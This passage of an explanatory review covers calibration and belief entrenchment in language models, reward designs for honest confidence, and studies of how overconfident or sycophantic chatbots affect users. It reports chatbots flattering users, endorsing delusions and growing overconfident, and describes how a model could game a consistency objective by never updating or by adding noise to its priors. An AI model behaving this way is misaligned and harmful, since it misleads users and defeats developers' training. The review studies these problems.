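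Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that such results arise because a model settles on a hypothesis in its first few words, and each later sentence agrees with it and adds to the model's confidence. In this account, only the initial hypothesis determines whether the answer is right, so further reasoning raises confidence without changing accuracy. This would produce entrenchment, but the account is too simple to describe real models, whose accuracy often improves as they reason.

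Their experiment does not support the theory either. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions and measured its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Calibration improved with more reasoning, as the error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy. But they also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every reasoning length. The two results cannot both be correct, because expected calibration error can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy.

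Nel attributes GPT-5.2's poor calibration to its extended reasoning, but he compared different models and did not vary how long any of them reasoned. The misread instruction is a more likely explanation for most of the difference.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model tries many replies and learns to produce those that get a high reward. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt doesn't increase the reward.

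Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p. This expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, so the model should still choose the best answer it can find.

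Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the honest 60% answer would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would score 0. Damani and colleagues show that some other penalties fail even when combined with the reward for correctness. The logarithmic score, for example, sets no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. With that penalty and the correctness reward combined, the 60% answer would receive about −0.07 on average, still less than the 0 for the deliberately wrong answer.

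The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Brier | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Brier | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
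| Correctness only, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the standard reward seems to have reported near-certainty almost every time. It was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions, and its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.37, which is what a constant confidence of 1 would produce. The three figures also match on the other datasets. Adding the Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar datasets, the model trained with the penalty had half the calibration error of the untrained model, but 0.21 is still large. It could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

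Damani and colleagues also tested whether reasoning specifically about uncertainty improves calibration. When they told the trained model to skip its written analysis of what might be wrong, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding such an analysis to the model trained with the standard reward lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Replies with an analysis were about twice as long, so longer reasoning went with better calibration in these tests. What the model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons, although the reward mattered far more than either.

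This reward depends only on the final confidence, so a model could earn it while its confidence drifts predictably, for instance by starting too cautious and ending at the right figure. That would be harmless for someone who reads only the answer.

### Teaching the update itself

Bayesian teaching directly trains how a model updates its beliefs, by having it imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian. He and colleagues attribute the method to Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2025), who found that language models did not revise their beliefs about a user's preferences the way a Bayesian would over several rounds of conversation.

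Imitation gives the model much more information than M does. In the tram example, the ideal Bayesian moves from 0.70 to 0.368 after the engineer says "late". A student that stays at 0.70 is too high by 0.332, so the error gives both the direction and the size of the missing update. The error is just as informative for a student that overreacts and drops to 0.127.

Ideal answers to train models on are hard to obtain. A program can calculate them for designed exercises about preferences, but not for most real arguments. He et al. also note that methods for making models more Bayesian often need additional structures, such as explicit networks of probabilities, which limits their practical use. Training on exercises would get around the lack of ideal answers only if what models learned carried over to ordinary questions.

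### Why M is a poor target on its own

Computing M requires neither outcomes nor a teacher, and He and colleagues suggest using it as a training objective. If it were the only objective, a model could easily reach the target of zero without reasoning well, by never updating its beliefs. Reinforcement learning tends to favor the easiest way to earn a reward, and leaving a belief unchanged is easier than weighing evidence correctly.

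Such training could make a model less accurate. With priors split evenly between 0.70 and 0.30, the reasoner who forgets her prior has an M of −0.64, a very poor score. If training taught her to ignore the engineer altogether, her M would improve to zero, but her Brier score would worsen from 0.160 to 0.210.

Besides refusing to update, a model could take the shortcut of starting at the extreme belief it would otherwise have reached, which the self-consistency loss might teach it to do. It could also mask its drift by adding random noise to its priors, which lowers M. If its priors have a standard deviation of 0.20, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 would reduce an M of 0.10 to zero, but the model would be as entrenched as before and slightly less accurate.

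Yuan and colleagues found a similar gap between coherence and accuracy in forecasts of related events. They trained a second model to revise groups of forecasts, penalising it for poor Brier scores, for breaking the rules of probability and for straying too far from the original forecasts. One rule of probability, for example, is that the chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 1. The model's revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed more than 80% of the inconsistency. Without the penalty for inconsistency, the Brier score improved by 9.7% instead, so the penalty made the forecasts more coherent but not more accurate. When GPT-5.1 revised the forecasts without any extra training, they satisfied every rule exactly, but the Brier score worsened by 4.0%.

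The trained model's improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7% when it saw only the original forecaster's probabilities and not its reasoning. Evidently, reasoning that leads to an overconfident answer can still contain useful information for a second reader.

A safer objective would combine M with the Brier score, so that a model could not gain by ignoring evidence. He et al. propose a related check, training on M and seeing whether the Brier score also improves. Both approaches need questions with known outcomes, so a developer would have to train on forecasts and hope the improvement carried over to matters of opinion.

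Preliminary experiments give limited grounds for that hope. Reinforcement learning with a Brier reward made models' forecasts of new events better calibrated and better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. It also made models somewhat less likely to favor inoffensive answers over accurate ones. But when researchers trained models on one measure of truth-seeking and tested them on another, the training had no effect or made results worse in about half the cases. No training on measures other than forecasting made the models' forecasts more accurate.

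## What more extreme answers do to the people who read them

An overconfident answer does harm mainly when someone acts on it. He et al. warn that entrenchment can mislead users, but they cite other researchers for this and did not test it. The warning holds only if a model's text grows more confident as the model reasons, readers take this confidence as a sign of accuracy, and they then rely on the answer or shift their views towards it. There is evidence for each step, but it comes from different models, tasks and people. No published study appears to have measured both the Martingale Score (M) of a set of replies and how far people trusted them, so the link between the two is an inference.

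### The judge is a reader too

The main evidence for growing confidence is that M is positive when models reason alone. Because the judge gives its own opinion after each paragraph, M partly measures how persuasive the reasoning is.

M can therefore predict the effect on users only if GPT-4o responds to text roughly as people do. Calculating M from the two human raters' beliefs would roughly but directly test whether the reasoning moves human readers further towards the side they started on.

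Many chatbots hide their reasoning or show only a summary of it. Their users see how confident the final answer sounds, but not the steps that led to it.

### Longer explanations, more trust

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely it was that a model was right, which is almost the same question that the judge answers. The 301 participants read answers to exam or trivia questions, with explanations, from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. They did not see the probabilities that the models assigned to those answers.

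People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers picked ones that covered the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of them right. Someone used to better answers from a chatbot would expect too much.

That can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities contained information about how reliable their answers were that readers could not get from the explanations.

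In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants trusted an answer least when it began with "I am not sure" and most when it began with "I am sure", although the researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to whether the answer was right. They also trusted long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, more than short ones of 24 to 34 words, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and the level of certainty. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance.

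A reply that spends ten paragraphs on reasons for one answer might therefore persuade readers partly because it is long. Length could also sway the judge, since He and colleagues list a preference for long answers among the known biases of judge models. Part of M could then come from the text getting longer, even if the model's own probability never changed. A researcher could test this by cutting the same reply off after different paragraphs, showing each version to different people and comparing their estimates with the outcomes.

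### Relying on confident wording

An earlier experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people act on an answer, which is different from trusting it. The 25 participants saw hard questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI agent's reply, then decided whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when it opened with certainty ("I'm certain it's") or with a plain statement ("The answer is"), and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt. A model can therefore sound certain without using any words for certainty. Only 5% of the 2023 models' answers to ordinary prompts included any expression of confidence or doubt.

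Other groups of 25 then played 50 rounds in which they saw Marvin's answers and learned after each choice whether he had been right. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. In one group, Marvin gave five wrong answers in confident words during the first 20 rounds. Participants relied on 81% of his confident answers in those rounds, although only 66% of those answers were right.

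Under the scoring rule, if 66% of Marvin's confident answers are right, relying on all of them earns an average of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points per answer, while looking them up earns zero. So unless participants could tell which answers were wrong, they should have relied on the confident ones even more often than they did, although Zhou and colleagues call their behavior overreliance.

The evidence for lasting damage is more convincing. Marvin's wording matched his accuracy in the last 30 rounds, but this group made the right choice only 86% of the time, compared with 97% over the whole game for a group that had never met an overconfident Marvin. They relied on his hedged answers, all of which were wrong, only 9% of the time. That is too rare to explain most of their mistakes, so they had probably also stopped trusting many confident answers that were right. People can therefore keep distrusting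 a model after it stops being overconfident. The groups were small, however, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who were not taking the task seriously.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

Marvin's users had no opinion to defend. When a user does have one, a chatbot can make her more extreme by amplifying her view, which is different from entrenching its own. A sycophantic chatbot would push two users with opposite opinions further apart, whereas an entrenched one would push both towards its first answer.

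Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested how agreement from chatbots affects people in three experiments with 3,285 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some talked to a version told to affirm their view, some to one told to question it, and some to one without special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and health care with GPT-5, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

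Conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with the disagreeable ones did the opposite. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but rated the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation. The facts drove the change in attitudes, and validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

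In these experiments, people's starting views predicted which way they would move, the same pattern as a positive M in a model. Someone who knows she is about to talk to an agreeable chatbot can expect to come away more certain, so by the martingale property she should discount what it tells her. But the experiments don't show that the disagreeable chatbots made anyone more accurate, because there is no agreed right answer on gun control.

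*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why one-sided facts could mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose a user puts the chance that the tram line opens on time at 0.70, and a chatbot gives her three favourable facts. She assumes that it picked them at random from the known facts about the project, and that favourable facts are 1.5 times as common in projects that finish on time as in late ones. Each fact multiplies her odds by 1.5, so her estimate rises to 0.89. But if the chatbot picked the facts because they suited her view, and could have found three such facts about any project, her estimate should have stayed at 0.70. Like Molavi's Bayesians, she reasons correctly from a mistaken assumption about which evidence could have reached her.

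United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a similar model in which an ideal Bayesian gradually becomes delusional because a chatbot affirms each bolder version of her hunch. This could happen to some Bayesians by bad luck, but not on average to Bayesians who understood how the chatbot chose its replies, because their expected belief would stay the same.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* also tested the idea on people trying to discover the rule behind sets of numbers. The 105 participants who used ordinary GPT became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and individual changes varied widely. The paper reports that ordinary GPT had the same effect as a version instructed to give examples that confirmed the user's guess, so the problem can arise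 even when no one has deliberately made the chatbot sycophantic.

A model's agreement can also affect what people intend to do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, one interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. In one experiment, described in a 2025 preprint with the same title, participants discussed a past conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds.

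### Feedback between a user and a chatbot

In longer conversations, users and chatbots can influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many believed, for example, that their chatbot was sentient. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

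The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message raises the odds of later ones. Each message's effect fades at a steady rate, but effects can accumulate if new delusional messages arrive before earlier effects have faded. The table shows the results, where one turn is one message from whichever party is being influenced.

| Influence | Turns until half the effect is gone | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message | Share of messages with odds at least 1.65 times higher |
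|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | × 1.3 | 12.5% |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | × 1.5 | 30.3% |
| User on own later messages | 2.40 | × 1.5 | 28.3% |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.52 | × 3.0 | 47.1% |

A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's own earlier messages did the most to sustain the delusion. Much of the gap between the last two rows arises because chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as users did, which gave the effects more chance to accumulate. Per message, chatbots influenced themselves only slightly more than users influenced themselves.

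Mehta and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's consistency with its own replies matters more than sycophancy. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models become more confident in an answer when shown that they gave it. But the two causes are hard to separate, because once a chatbot has agreed with a user, staying consistent means continuing to agree. A single sycophantic reply could therefore sustain a delusion long after the user has stopped pressing for agreement. A researcher could separate the two causes by inserting an earlier reply in which the chatbot contradicts the user, then checking whether its next replies agree with that reply or with the user.

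The logs can't establish that the chatbots caused anything. The statistical model fit the data significantly worse without the chatbots' influence on users, but this shows only that the chatbots' messages help predict what users write next. The model lets the baseline rate of delusional messages vary between people, but not between conversations. If a user discusses a sentient chatbot in one conversation and her tax return in another, delusional messages will cluster in the first even if no message influences the next. The labelling may add to this clustering, because the language model read the three preceding messages before labelling each one. About a third of the user messages it labelled delusional were not delusional according to the majority of three human raters.

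The sample is also highly selected. Most participants came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the results don't show how often such loops occur among ordinary users. Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical, but researchers could still test whether a chatbot withdraws a false claim after endorsing it.

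### The lock-in hypothesis

A similar loop could affect whole populations. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, people adopt some of the models' views, and developers train new models on what those people write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this could eventually lock a population into false beliefs that new evidence hardly changes. Two of them also helped develop the Martingale Score.

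In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every person takes a new, imprecise measurement, and the AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result back. Each person treats this report as independent information, although it already includes her own estimate. Let λ1 be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief and λ2 the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking the belief at face value. With N − 1 people, each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of an old opinion by

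(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

If this number is above 1, old opinions gain weight exponentially while new measurements add weight at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of a wrong value. If the number is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the right value. With 100 people and both weights at 0.12, the number is 1.44, and ten round trips multiply the weight of an early opinion by 38. With both weights at 0.08, the number is 0.64, and about 1% of the original weight is left after ten round trips.

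Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so the threshold may be harder to pass with millions of users than it looks. The model also assumes that nobody ever notices the double counting. In the model, even an AI that combined everyone's opinions without bias, rather than entrenching its own view, could produce lock-in if its users mistook their own views for independent confirmation.

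The researchers also simulated 100 agents using GPT-4.1 Nano. An "authority", simulated with the same model, summarized the agents' opinions on a topic from r/ChangeMyView, and the agents then revised their opinions. On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale between two opposing positions. The convergence is not surprising, since the agents were copies of one model, were told to trust the same source, and received no new evidence. The shift to an extreme is more interesting because a fair summary of mixed opinions should stay near the middle, but it could come from GPT-4.1 Nano's own opinions on the topics. Rerunning the simulation with an authority that cannot read the agents' opinions would show how much the feedback contributes to this shift.

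Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence of the loop among real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations on a site that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied the ideas about morality, politics and religion were in users' messages. They reasoned that if the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster whenever the site switches to a version of GPT trained on newer human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Over the longer term, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, the estimated effect of the switches was negative on all six measures of variety but statistically significant on only two.

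The method relies on other influences changing smoothly, so that a sudden bend in the trend can be attributed to the switch. But a new version also has different strengths, so people may start using it for different things the day it comes out, which would produce the same bend without any feedback from earlier users' beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, and call for randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. Variety is also only a rough proxy for belief, since someone can write about fewer subjects without changing her mind about any of them.

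### When caution misleads

Making answers less extreme would not necessarily help readers. A reply that ends at a probability of 0.70 when 0.97 is justified also misleads them. In another of Zhou and colleagues' groups, Marvin hedged five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right choice in only 66% of those rounds, compared with 76% in the group with the overconfident Marvin, because they looked up answers they could have trusted. Once his wording matched his accuracy, they recovered fully and made the right choice 98% of the time, so excessive hedging did less lasting damage than overconfidence.

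Readers also disagree about what a hedge means. When Marvin used phrases that fell between certainty and doubt, some participants relied on him and others didn't. A number would be more precise, but Zhou and colleagues note that people find numerical confidence hard to interpret.

Even a well-chosen hedge may not improve decisions, because learning that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader can find a better one. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which an explanation's wording happened to match the model's own probability, participants were better at judging whether the model was right, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Across the exam experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

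Readers' preferences may discourage models from hedging. Developers often train models with a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict which replies people will like. Zhou and colleagues tested one and found that it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, openly confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Readers also treat plain statements as certain. A reply about the tram line that ended at a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.97 would therefore help readers little if its last sentence were still "The line will open on time."
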